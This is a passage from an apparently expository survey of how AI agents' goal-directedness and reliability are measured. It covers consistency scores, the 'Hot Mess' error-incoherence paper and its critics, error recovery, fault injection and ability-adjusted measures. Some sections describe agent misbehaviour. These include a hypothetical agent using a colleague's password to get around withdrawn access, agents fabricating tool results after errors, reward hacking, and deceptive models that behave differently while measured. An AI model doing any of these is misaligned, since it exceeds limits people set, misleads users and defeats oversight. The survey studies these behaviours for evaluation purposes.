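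When agents could retry up to five times with feedback on what they had misunderstood, pass^3 reached 63.2% for GPT-5, 70.6% for Claude and 63.4% for Kimi. Retries without specific feedback helped less. Kimi gained the most, which suggests that much of its inconsistency came from not knowing what the scorer required, though it could also have learned better methods from the feedback.

### Whether failures resemble each other

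Outcome consistency treats all failures as the same. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme that appeared in January, look at how failures differ. They ask whether very capable AIs will fail by systematically pursuing the wrong goal or by being "a hot mess" whose actions serve no goal at all. They start from a standard result in statistics:

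error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how far its individual answers scatter around that average. Statisticians usually measure both across many separately trained models, but Hägele and colleagues measure them across repeated answers from a single model. Error-incoherence is the variance as a share of the total error, summed over all questions. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and it approaches 1 if its mistakes average out to the right answer.

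For example, suppose the correct answer to a multiple-choice question is A. A model that always picks B has an error-incoherence of 0, because none of its error comes from variance. A model that never picks A but divides its choices evenly between B, C and D has an error-incoherence of one third, under the version of the measure that uses squared differences. Outcome consistency is 1 in both cases, because both models are always wrong. Error-incoherence is therefore more useful for finding unintended targets, since it can distinguish a model that keeps returning to one wrong answer from a model that varies among several.

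The measure has a simpler meaning for tests that a program can only pass or fail. If the program passes with probability p, then the error is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p), so the error-incoherence is

p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p.

For many tests, error-incoherence is the chance that a randomly chosen failure would have been a success on another attempt. Trying again therefore often works when error-incoherence is high, but the agent usually fails at the same place when it is low.

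Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were current in the summer of 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge (the GPQA and MMLU benchmarks), repairs to real software (SWE-bench) and questions about an AI's attitudes, such as how it would respond to being disconnected. They collected at least 30 samples for nearly every question. For each attempted software repair, they recorded which of the project's tests it passed.

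Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions in every setting the researchers examined. This could be because models reason for longer about harder questions, so the researchers also divided the answers to each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy. However, asking models to reason for longer slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

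The effect of model size was mixed. On easy MMLU questions, larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, but the data were noisy. Larger models still had lower bias and variance, but on the hardest questions variance fell more slowly than bias, so it made up a growing share of the remaining error.

Averaging several answers reduces variance without affecting bias. When Hägele and colleagues averaged groups of up to 32 answers from o4-mini, the variance was inversely proportional to the size of the group. An agent usually can't average its actions this way, because actions such as sending an email can't be undone or averaged. But it can look at the result of each action and correct its course, which also stops errors from accumulating and is what the behavioural definition requires.

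### More success with less coherent failures

Error-incoherence can rise because an agent has improved. Suppose an earlier agent always succeeds on 60 out of 100 tasks and always fails on the other 40. A later agent also always succeeds on the first 60, and it succeeds in three out of four runs on each of the other 40.

| Measure | Earlier agent | Later agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 60% | 90% |
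| Pass^8 | 60% | 64% |
| Outcome consistency | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Error-incoherence | 0% | 75% |

If each of the 40 difficult tasks contains an obstacle that would spoil a fixed plan, the earlier agent never gets past it and the later agent usually does. The later agent is then more goal-directed on these tasks, yet it is less consistent and its failures are less coherent. Pass^8 rises only slightly, because an agent that succeeds 75% of the time has a 10% chance of succeeding eight times in a row.

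So error-incoherence can rise even when goal-directedness also rises a lot. The rise would be evidence that goal-directedness had declined only if we also knew that the agent was reaching its target less often or coping with fewer disturbances. Hägele and colleagues deliberately chose a relative measure because they wanted to know what a model's errors are like, regardless of how many it makes.

### Criticisms and replies

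Much of the criticism concerned the word "incoherence", which the paper originally used on its own. A critic argued in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the paper shifted between its technical definition and the ordinary meaning of the word. Under the technical definition, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent even though it would hardly ever make a mistake, and a broken model that gave the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent.

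In the comments on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, one of the "Hot Mess" paper's authors largely accepted the point about language, proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and said that the paper hadn't studied how few errors models make or whether the errors within a single run are related. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence". In a second reply, the research team defended the substance. They accepted that the broken model counts as coherent, but argued that if a very capable model did pursue a goal it wasn't trained for, we should prefer that it do so inconsistently across copies and over time.

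The critic also thought the abstract overstated the effect of size, because error-incoherence stayed the same or fell in most comparisons. The team replied that two of its three settings showed a clear positive relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence. But one of the two was a survey in which people ranked animals, organisations and AI models by how intelligent and coherent they seemed, and the other used small models trained on a single artificial problem. For ordinary language models the evidence is mixed, and Hägele and colleagues call the relationship "inconsistent" in their revised blog post. They describe the finding about longer tasks as their most robust.

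That finding isn't trivial, because many mistakes are bias and it could have come out the other way. A model that lacks the knowledge to answer a question may fail in the same way every time, and on a pass-or-fail test, making the test harder lowers the error-incoherence if nothing else changes. One commenter had called the finding trivial on the grounds that models make more mistakes on harder tasks and that mistakes are variance.

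*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, also on LessWrong but by a different critic, suggests that long answers to the same question would vary more whoever was answering. A short chain of reasoning may plausibly support only one or two of the possible answers, while a long chain can support more. This is a serious objection to concluding that long reasoning makes models less coherent, especially for multiple-choice questions. Long answers do still vary more, and that is enough for predicting what failures will look like.

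Another objection was that companies are working hard to build agents that stay coherent over long tasks, so it is odd to predict growing incoherence. The research team replied that companies are trying to reduce total error, not to change the balance between bias and variance. It also said it expects that as models get smarter, they will act more like optimisers of the outcomes they were trained to achieve. The dispute is about what happens when models fail to achieve those outcomes.

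### Which claim the result counts against

The paper's artificial problem comes closest to a direct test of goal-directedness. Hägele and colleagues trained models of different sizes to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. They then started each model at random points and let it continue from its own previous steps. A goal-directed system should reach the same point from every starting point and correct its errors on the way.

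Larger models got closer to the lowest point. Their bias fell faster than their variance, so their remaining error was also more incoherent. In this experiment, goal-directedness and error-incoherence therefore rose together as the models grew. The researchers concluded that models learn the correct objective faster than they learn to keep to it over long sequences of steps. This conclusion applies to small models imitating one procedure and may not extend to agents that have learned from a wide range of tasks.

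The paper's results therefore give little reason to doubt that agents are becoming more goal-directed towards the targets people set. They are stronger evidence against the claim that failing agents usually pursue the same wrong target each time, because bias would then make up more of the error on these tasks. Even consistent errors needn't come from a wrong target. As the critic in the first LessWrong post pointed out, a small model may miss the right answer in the same direction every time because it lacks ability.

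The evidence against wrong targets is also limited to tasks with a clear right answer, where the researchers thought the training objective wasn't seriously wrong. They expect consistent errors to matter more when developers reward the wrong thing, so they recommend more research on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what its developers wanted. They also argue that a deceptive model, which hides its aims until it can act on them, would show up as bias because it would consistently bring about an outcome people didn't want. The critic objected that such a model could look friendly and incoherent while anyone was measuring it. The critic seems right that these measurements can't rule this out, and ordinary reliability tests can't rule out a treacherous turn either.

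Variance between runs also doesn't show that each run lacks a target. An agent might adopt a different wrong target every time and pursue each one firmly, like the agent that looked for the cheapest flight and then the fastest. One commenter thought that an agent whose target changes so easily between runs would probably also change it during a long run, and so achieve very little. This is plausible, but testing it would require tracking the target within each run, which the paper doesn't do.

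Another LessWrong post, *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, suggests a way to investigate this. Its author suspects that most incoherence on long tasks occurs because the model loses track of information about its goal that it received thousands of words earlier. An experimenter could test this by taking runs that went wrong, repeating the relevant information just before the error and checking whether the model now acts correctly. The post reports no results. If the reminder usually worked, the link between long runs and incoherent errors would be evidence that agents keep to their goals less reliably as a run goes on, and therefore evidence against goal-directedness itself.

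## Recovery from errors and injected faults

In a recovery test, something goes wrong at a known point, and the test shows whether the agent gets back on course. Recovery tests are closer to the behavioural definition of goal-directedness than time horizons or consistency scores are, because that definition concerns what a system does after a disturbance. Repeated runs mostly show how an agent behaves when nothing in particular has gone wrong.

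An agent may have to recover from its own error, such as a wrong date in a booking form, or from an outside fault, such as an airline server that stops responding. Agents tend to make errors where they find the task hardest. A skilled agent that errs only on difficult steps may therefore recover from a smaller share of its errors than a weak agent that also errs on easy ones. Outside faults avoid this problem because an experimenter can give every agent the same fault at the same point.

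### Earlier errors in the context

A language model's input includes its own earlier outputs, including any errors. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested how those errors affect later steps. They gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Because the researchers supplied both the knowledge and the plan, a model could fail only by carrying out the plan incorrectly.

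The main test used seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which answered without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Larger models kept the total correct for longer, but even for the best, Qwen3-32B, the chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns.

The accuracy of individual turns also fell as the task went on, which could have been because the conversation was getting longer or because it contained more errors. To find out, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was somewhat lower than at the start, so length had an effect. It fell further as the share of errors rose. The researchers call this second effect self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from training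 models to continue a text in the most likely way, since after many wrong answers another wrong answer is likely.

Making the models larger didn't help with this. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model, all with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were correct, but they still got worse as the share of errors rose. The accuracy of Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong.

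So for some models, errors make later errors more likely, which is one way the hazard could rise during a task.

However, steady accuracy at turn 100 doesn't show that a model can recover from errors. The researchers scored each turn by whether the model had updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong. Suppose the total should be 60, the model has reported 57, and the next number is −10. Then 47 counts as a correct update, but the model would have to answer 50 to correct its earlier error. The researchers also measured how often a model completed the whole task without a mistake, and they acknowledge that this measure gives no credit for self-correction. The reasoning models resisted the influence of past errors, but the experiment doesn't establish that they would correct one.

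In a further test, the researchers told models to check the previous total on every turn and recalculate it if necessary. This helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the checking used up their context window, and their accuracy then collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking. Deleting all but the most recent turns worked better, but this hid the errors from the model, so it didn't have to correct them.

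### How often agents recover from their own errors

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) studied nine models on four artificial tasks over 10,664 runs. In one task, the agent followed a hidden chain of links, calling a tool at each link to find the next. DeepSeek-V3 always succeeded on chains of two or four links, but its success rate fell to 67% at eight and 27% at sixteen. GPT-4o mini fell from 100% at four links to 7% at sixteen. Across long runs, average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. Mittal writes that "once an agent errs it rarely recovers" but doesn't give a recovery rate.

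This decline looks like self-conditioning, but part of it may be a single error counted many times. In another of Mittal's tasks, the model makes a series of edits to a short piece of text, and one misapplied edit makes every later version wrong. The model could apply all the remaining edits correctly and still appear to fail at every later step. Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring each update separately.

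Shortening the context helped in Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, but Mittal found that it made success fall faster as tasks got longer. The difference may be due to the tasks. Keeping a running total requires only the last answer and the next number, and Sinha and colleagues propose shortening the context only for tasks of this kind. Mittal suggests that shortening it can remove reasoning the agent still needs.

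Mittal's figures need some caution because most of the models are small or old, and one set of projections doesn't match the paper's own formula. The formula calculates the success rate by raising the reliability per step to the power of the number of steps, as in the 100-step example without recovery. With the paper's average reliability of 61%, the success rate at eight steps should be about 2%, but the paper projects 42%.

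Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic settings by reading annotated failures from three benchmarks. They judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on the shopping benchmark WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld, which simulates household tasks, resembled self-conditioning. In one GAIA failure, the agent kept repeating an action that had not worked. These judgements are subjective and, like METR's failure labels, exclude runs in which an agent made an error and recovered.

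*How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports how often agents recover from particular kinds of error in their own output when hardware faults, rather than a lack of skill, cause them. Agents recovered in between 3.3% and 25.9% of the runs that contained malformed tool calls, depending on the model. Some agents saw that the change they wanted hadn't happened and sent a corrected call. Others compared their call with the tool's specification and found the mismatch.

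The recovery rate was 0% for "token storms", in which the model's output contained no valid action. But the benchmark, AgentDojo, ends a run when this happens, so the agents had no chance to recover. The same models might have done better in a scaffold that asked them to try again.

### The Princeton robustness scores

For outside faults, Rabanser and colleagues define three kinds of robustness. Fault robustness concerns tools that fail. Environment robustness concerns changes to the format of data and tools that leave the meaning the same, and prompt robustness concerns rephrased instructions. Each score compares the success rate under the disturbance with the normal success rate. For faults, it is

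R_fault = min(A_fault / A_0, 1),

where A_fault is the success rate with faults and A_0 is the success rate without them.

The group injected faults into tool calls with a probability of 20%. About 90% of these faults were timeouts, server errors, rate limits or lost connections, and the rest were incomplete, malformed or empty responses. They also changed the environment, for example by renaming "flight_number" to "flightNumber" and writing 14:00 as 2:00 PM. To test prompt robustness, they had GPT-4o rewrite each instruction in five ways, imitating the typos and abbreviations of real users.

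Most models scored close to 1 for fault and environment robustness on τ-bench and also scored high on GAIA. Prompt robustness varied much more. Most frontier models lost little accuracy on τ-bench when the instructions were reworded, but several lost a lot on GAIA. The researchers suggest that τ-bench's airline tasks allow only a few sensible sequences of actions, so a slight misreading does little harm, whereas on GAIA it can lead an agent to run an entirely different web search. They found it counterintuitive that agents could handle technical failures and still be sensitive to wording.

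This is less surprising for goal-directedness, because a failed tool blocks one way of reaching the goal, while a rephrased instruction, like an ambiguous one, can change which goal the agent pursues. Low prompt robustness is therefore weak evidence that an agent isn't goal-directed. Rephrasing can also make a task easier or harder. In one of the group's examples, the agent has to find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is. A rewritten version names France and Paris, which saves the agent two steps.

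### How many faults reached the agent

The high fault scores are weaker evidence of recovery than they appear. In the group's published pseudocode, the software that injects a fault also retries the failed call up to three times. The successive retries have a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of working, so all three fail only 10.5% of the time. With faults injected into 20% of calls, the agent sees a fault on only about 2% of them.

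An agent that makes five calls would see at least one fault in about 10% of its runs, and one that makes ten calls in about 19%. Let f be the share of otherwise successful runs in which a fault reaches the agent, and r the share of those runs that the agent rescues. Then

R_fault = 1 − f(1 − r).

An agent that makes five calls per run and never recovers from a fault would still score about 0.90. With faults this mild, the score can barely distinguish an agent that re-plans well from one that follows a fixed script.

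Like a time horizon, the ratio also doesn't show how many setbacks there were or how many the agent overcame. An agent that meets faults in 10% of runs and recovers in half of them scores 0.95, the same as one that meets faults in 50% of runs and recovers in 90% of them. The second agent has given far more evidence of convergence under perturbation.

### Robustness and task difficulty

GAIA has three levels of difficulty, from tasks with one or two steps to tasks with six or more steps and several tools. All the models were less accurate on harder tasks, but Rabanser and colleagues found no systematic relationship between difficulty and robustness. For most models, the fault and environment scores were about the same at every level. They suggest that robustness may depend more on a model's architecture or training than on its ability to reason about a particular task.

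This weakens the case for inferring robustness from success on long tasks. If agents failed at harder tasks mainly because they coped badly with disturbances, extra faults should have reduced performance proportionately more on those tasks, especially since longer runs give faults more chances to occur. They didn't, which suggests that harder tasks are hard for other reasons, such as the knowledge or planning they require.

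But the result doesn't rule out a connection. Scores that are all close to 1 can't vary much with difficulty. The result also comes from comparing easy and hard tasks for the same model, whereas a rising time horizon is a difference between models. Across models, the group found that robustness generally improves with size, so more capable agents may still be more robust.

### Retrying without re-planning

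Suppose the travel office's script makes ten calls to the airline's server, and each call has a 20% chance of failing at random. The script completes only 11% of its bookings. If someone adds a rule to retry each failed call up to three times, a call fails all four attempts only 0.16% of the time, and the script completes about 98% of its bookings. Its fault robustness is then 0.98, although it responds to each failure only by repeating the same call.

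*Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) lists several rules like this that come with popular agent frameworks, including LangChain software for handling tool errors and a Google plugin that retries a failed tool up to three times. Unlike a plain retry, the plugin may also lead the model to change its approach, because it gives the model guidance on reflecting on the failure.

An agent framework's error handling may matter more for recovery than the size of the model. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) tested two of OpenAI's open models, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, in three agent frameworks. The faults, most of them permanent, reduced the average task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The larger model didn't keep a larger share of its normal score than the smaller one, but the share did vary between frameworks. A framework contributes to the agent's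 goal-directedness if it finds another route to the goal, but not if it only repeats the failed call.

Permanent faults are therefore more informative than temporary ones, if another route exists. *When Tools Fail* (2026) introduces ToolMaze, a benchmark that varies how long a fault lasts and how many alternative routes the agent may need to consider. The agent can overcome temporary faults by retrying, but permanent ones force it to find a different route or stop. The airline's redesign was similar to a permanent fault, since retrying would not have helped the script.

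Developers can also train agents to recover. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) reviews PALADIN, a training method that injects errors into practice runs and raised the recovery rate from about 24% to 90%. If a test uses the same kinds of error as the training, an agent may do well by learning a standard response to each. Recovery from unfamiliar faults would be better evidence that the agent can find new ways to reach its goal.

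### Noticing a fault, changing course and recovering

Kraishan separately measured several stages of recovery that a single success rate combines. Six models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families worked on 24 tasks in simulated systems such as travel booking and share trading. Kraishan injected one fault at a known step and recorded whether the agent treated the result as a problem, whether its next action was different, and what state the run ended in. A run counted as a recovery if it ended in the same state as a fault-free run by the same model.

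| Condition | Treated as a problem | Same final state | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% | 0.0 |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 0.5 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 1.5 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 1.9 |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% | 0.6 |

The first row is the baseline for the others. Two runs without any fault ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, so a recovery rate of 59.6% after a timeout doesn't mean that timeouts ruined 40% of the runs. Only a missing tool clearly reduced recovery, and even that figure is hard to interpret unless we know that the agent could have completed the task with its other tools.

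This definition of recovery suits the behavioural definition in one respect: it compares the agent's state with the one it would normally have reached, whether or not the benchmark's designer wanted that state. An agent could therefore, in principle, recover towards an unintended target. But the normal state varied a lot between runs, so it is a poor guide to whether the agent had a target at all.

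An agent can appear to recover from a wrong value without noticing it. Agents missed the problem in 41% of the runs with wrong values, yet they ended in the usual state about as often as they did without a fault. Kraishan explains that a wrong value often changed what the agent told the user but not what it did to the system. In those runs, the fault didn't threaten the measured outcome, so reaching that outcome isn't evidence of convergence.

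Changing the next action didn't guarantee recovery either. Compared with similar models without extended reasoning, reasoning models noticed problems 9 percentage points less often and changed their next action 10 points more often, but they recovered no more often. A different action isn't always better, since the best response to a timeout may be to send the same call again. Kraishan also stopped runs after 15 tool calls, and 27% of runs reached that limit, so some agents might have recovered with more calls.

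*Bench2Robust* (2026) uses a simpler recovery rate, the share of runs that still succeed after a particular tool returns a particular error. It also records how often runs succeed after the agent switches to another tool, but warns that this isn't the probability that switching causes success. Agents may switch mainly on easier tasks, for example.

### Stopping, asking and making things up

Some faults leave no legitimate way to finish the task. Suppose the travel office withdraws the agent's access to the booking system. One agent asks the customer what to do, and another logs in with a colleague's password and buys the ticket. If the grader checks only whether a ticket exists, asking counts as failure and using the password counts as recovery. Training agents on that score would reward them for getting around limits people had set.

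*Bench2Robust* includes cases where the agent should recognise that no route remains, and ToolMaze treats a controlled stop as a possible response to a permanent fault. Evaluators should score these cases separately, because stopping at once is correct when no legitimate route remains but otherwise shows little persistence. Asking for help is more ambiguous, because the agent may be pursuing the target by other means or handing the difficult part of the task to someone else.

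An agent can also finish a run by inventing the missing result. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that agents sometimes did this even after receiving an error message. If a flight search returns nothing and the agent makes up a departure time, the run may look complete even though the customer is no closer to booking a flight. Any recovery rate that relies on the agent's final message could therefore count fabricated results as recoveries.

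*AgentFaultBench* (Sachin Gupta, 2026) guards against this by checking the files and issues that agents leave in a software project, and whether the agents read and verified what they were supposed to. In its main experiment, advice on how to recover changed the success rate by −8.3, 0 and +1.1 percentage points in three comparisons with a neutral reminder. A revised policy later did better, with at least 161 successes in 192 runs compared with 142. But the improvement came from GPT-4o mini. Sol and Claude already completed every task from which recovery was possible, so, as with the Princeton scores, the results can't be used to rank those two agents.

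### What a recovery rate needs to record

For a recovery rate to count as evidence of convergence, evaluators need records of the following:

- **The fault:** when it occurred, whether it reached the agent, and whether it would have spoiled the agent's original plan.
- **The response:** what the agent did next, and whether the model chose a new approach or the scaffold repeated the old one.
- **The outcome:** the final state of the environment, compared with a target named in advance.
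- **The alternatives:** whether a permitted route to the target remained, and whether the agent had the tools to use it.
- **The comparison runs:** several runs of the same task without the fault.

An evaluator can use a replay to check whether a fault would have spoiled the agent's plan. The evaluator records the agent's actions in runs without faults, then repeats them with the fault present, including any automatic retries by the scaffold. If the replay succeeds, the original plan works despite the fault, so the fault didn't test re-planning.

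Evaluators could then correct for the script's success in much the same way as Lee and McShea correct for chance. Let B be the agent's success rate without faults, A its success rate with faults, and S the success rate of the replay with the same faults. The share of the script's losses that the agent avoids is

(A − S) / (B − S).

If B is 80%, S is 20% and A is 65%, the agent avoids 75% of the losses. A script that only retries scores 0, because A and S are equal. When faults are so mild that the replay does as well as the agent did without them, B equals S and the score is undefined. The Princeton ratio would be close to 1 in that case.

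Even the corrected score doesn't separate persistence from skill.

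## Tests that separate goal-directedness from ability

To separate persistence from skill, we need an independent estimate of what an agent can do, so we can work out how much of its ability it used.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) tests goal-directedness separately from ability. It defines goal-directedness as an agent's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. By this definition, a weak agent that does its best is fully goal-directed even if it fails, and is more goal-directed than a very able agent that doesn't try.

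### Having an ability and using it

The formula places the agent's actual performance on a scale between random behaviour and full use of its abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (full use − random).

Each term in the formula is an average result on the same task. A score of 1 means the agent made full use of its abilities, 0 means it did no better than chance, and a negative score means it did worse than chance. A score above 1 would show that the testers had underestimated its abilities. The formula resembles Lee and McShea's correction for chance, except that the top of the scale is the agent's own best performance rather than a perfect result.

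The tasks involve building towers from three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In the simplest task, the agent has to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure any block as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error of around 10%. In another task, the agent knows the heights and only has to say how to divide all the blocks into two towers so that the lower one is as high as possible. In a harder version, it also has to build the towers, with a 20% chance that any action is replaced by a random one and a 20% chance that an irrelevant Wikipedia passage appears. In the hardest version, the agent also isn't told the heights.

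The difficult part is estimating what full use would achieve. For the two-block tower, Everitt and colleagues first asked each model only to estimate the height of a single block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated an agent that makes errors of this size on every block and stacks the two it estimates to be tallest. Their estimate for full use is the average over 10,000 simulated towers. For the other tasks, they also tested how many arrangements a model could generate, how accurately it could evaluate them, whether it could pick the best one, and whether it could build an arrangement someone else had chosen. They combined the results in similar simulations.

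Suppose two agents each have five blocks. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the two tallest make one of 17.5 cm. One agent can measure blocks almost perfectly, but it measures only three and stacks the two tallest of those, which gives 16.25 cm on average. The other agent estimates heights badly, so it would average only 16 cm even if it used its abilities fully. But it measures all five blocks about as carefully as it would measure one, and averages 15.9 cm.

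| Agent | Random | Full use | Actual | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able, stops early | 15 cm | 17.5 cm | 16.25 cm | 0.5 |
| Weaker, persists | 15 cm | 16 cm | 15.9 cm | 0.9 |

The able agent builds the higher tower but has the lower goal-directedness score. Any metric that counts only results would rank the able agent higher.

### Results of the block tests

The researchers tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, the oldest being GPT-3.5 Turbo. Most did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and it was unclear from the data whether they fell short at all.

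Much of the shortfall came from careless measurement. Every model measured each block fewer times when finding its height was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them, which made its towers worse than they could have been. To test whether the longer conversation caused the shortfall, the researchers also led the Gemini models through the subtasks one by one in a single conversation. The models usually did better this way than when they managed the whole task themselves, so length explains only part of the gap.

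Goal-directedness was only weakly related to task performance. The GPT-4 models were almost perfect at building a specified arrangement, but when they also had to choose the arrangement, they did no better than the other models. No model did this combined task perfectly, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored close to full use of their ability on it. This is the most direct evidence that goal-directedness in this sense can differ from a success rate. Nobody seems to have tested the same agents for both goal-directedness and pass^k or fault robustness, so we can't say how closely those scores would agree.

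The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Apart from the Gemini models, the order was also similar in a test where a tower of 15 blocks collapses partway through and the agent can rebuild it or give up. This suggests the score reflects a fairly general tendency. However, all the tasks used blocks, and an agent can rebuild a fallen tower by repeating the same moves, much as a script retries a failed call.

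Instructions had a limited effect. Gemini 2.0 Flash built higher two-block towers when told to "really go for it" and lower ones when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it remained well below the result expected if it had fully used its abilities.

These results depend on the agent trying hard on the small tasks. If it was careless there too, the full-use figure is too low and its goal-directedness score too high. The agent must also understand how the small tasks fit together, or a lack of planning ability will look like a lack of effort. Everitt and colleagues checked the transcripts and found that models nearly always had the right approach, but they had to hint to the models that their first guess at an arrangement might not be the best. Developers may also have trained the models to keep answers short or finish quickly, so a model that stops measuring early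 may be pursuing that aim instead of the one in the prompt.

The models are now old, and the researchers left out reasoning models because these often invented the environment's replies. Nobody seems to have replicated the work on newer models. We can therefore infer little from the scores about agents that can work for hours, but evaluators could apply the method to such agents wherever a task divides into parts that can be tested separately.

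### How well a goal predicts behaviour

An older measure does not require an estimate of ability. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. The paper proposes that a system is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that we can predict its choices by assuming it optimises that function.

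To calculate the score, we choose a candidate goal and imagine one system for each possible level of success at it. Each system behaves as randomly as it can while still achieving its level of success. We then find the imagined system that best predicts the real system's choices. The score is how much better it predicts them than random guessing does.

Their example is a mouse with a piece of cheese to its left or right. If the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability p, its score is

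ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

A mouse that chooses at random scores 0, one that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does scores 0.69. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable. MacDermott and colleagues note that putting a minus sign on the score when performance is worse than random would fix this.

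The score can be the same for two mice that differ in ability and in how fully they use it. Suppose one mouse has a poor sense of smell, which points the right way 80% of the time, and always follows it. Another always knows where the cheese is but goes the other way in 20% of trials. Both reach the cheese 80% of the time, so both score 0.19. Random choice would succeed 50% of the time, while full use of its abilities would get the first mouse to the cheese 80% of the time and the second every time. Everitt and colleagues' formula therefore gives the first mouse a score of 1 and the second 0.6.

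If an observer knew what each mouse smelled and included that in the model, the first mouse's choices would be perfectly predictable and its score would rise to 0.69. But this requires knowing what information the mouse has, and it wouldn't help with a mouse that knew the right way but kept stumbling.

On any one task, clumsiness does lower the score. In a small grid world with a cliff, the score fell from 2.4 to 0.2 as the researchers raised the chance of a random move from 10% to 50%. The score also falls when the goal is easier to reach. When they enlarged the goal from one square to four, the best possible agent's score halved, from 37.8 to 18.9. More ways of moving lead to a larger goal, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. A success rate doesn't correct for this, so an agent can get a perfect one on tasks that almost any behaviour would complete.

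The measure also covers only the situations that actually occur. In the three months before the airline redesigned its website, the travel office's script and its re-planning agent could have made the same choices and received the same score. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that future work could deliberately change the circumstances to separate real goals from ones that only happen to fit the behavior. Their measure would then be much closer to convergence under perturbation. So far they have calculated it only in small artificial worlds, and they warn that calculating it may be infeasible in complex ones.

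Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective. A mouse heading for the cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and the observer must choose which goal to test. They conclude that a score only indicates how well a chosen model fits the system, though they accept that Everitt and colleagues' method could help separate having a goal from being able to reach it. Their objection is a good reason not to treat a score as a fact about the agent alone, but evaluators can still compare agents if they fix the goal and the range of situations in advance.

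### Mistakes that fit the agent's own map

An agent can also choose badly because it has misunderstood its situation. Arghal and colleagues looked for such cases by examining a model's internals. Their agent, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, received a text map of a grid and moved one square at a time towards a goal.

Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no statistically significant difference to how the agent played. But the share of its moves that were the best available fell as the grids got harder, from 97% on the smallest grids to 79% on the largest, and from 100% on open grids to 67% in mazes. These figures alone don't show whether the agent was trying less hard in the mazes or was just worse at finding its way through them.

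The researchers therefore trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a model's internal activity. One probe reconstructed the agent's apparent map of the grid and got roughly 70% of the squares right. It placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but was less accurate about walls. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map. In those cases, the agent may have been heading for its goal with a faulty idea of where things were, which would be a failure of ability rather than goal-directedness.

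This evidence is weaker than it first appears, because an inaccurate map will make some wrong moves look right by chance, and the agent's moves overall fitted the real grid better than the reconstructed one. When the researchers edited the model's internal activity to change its map, its choices changed only if they edited every layer at once, so they haven't established that the reconstructed map guides the agent's moves.

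Neither poor ability nor low effort explains the results of another experiment well. When the grid contained a key but no door, the agent still collected the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves took it towards the key. When two routes were equally short and a key lay on one of them, it collected the key in 67% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, this association pulled its behaviour slightly towards a target that nobody had set. The success rate on the grids with a key but no door doesn't reveal this, because the agent still reached the assigned goal in 98.9% of those runs.

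### Keeping a goal under pressure

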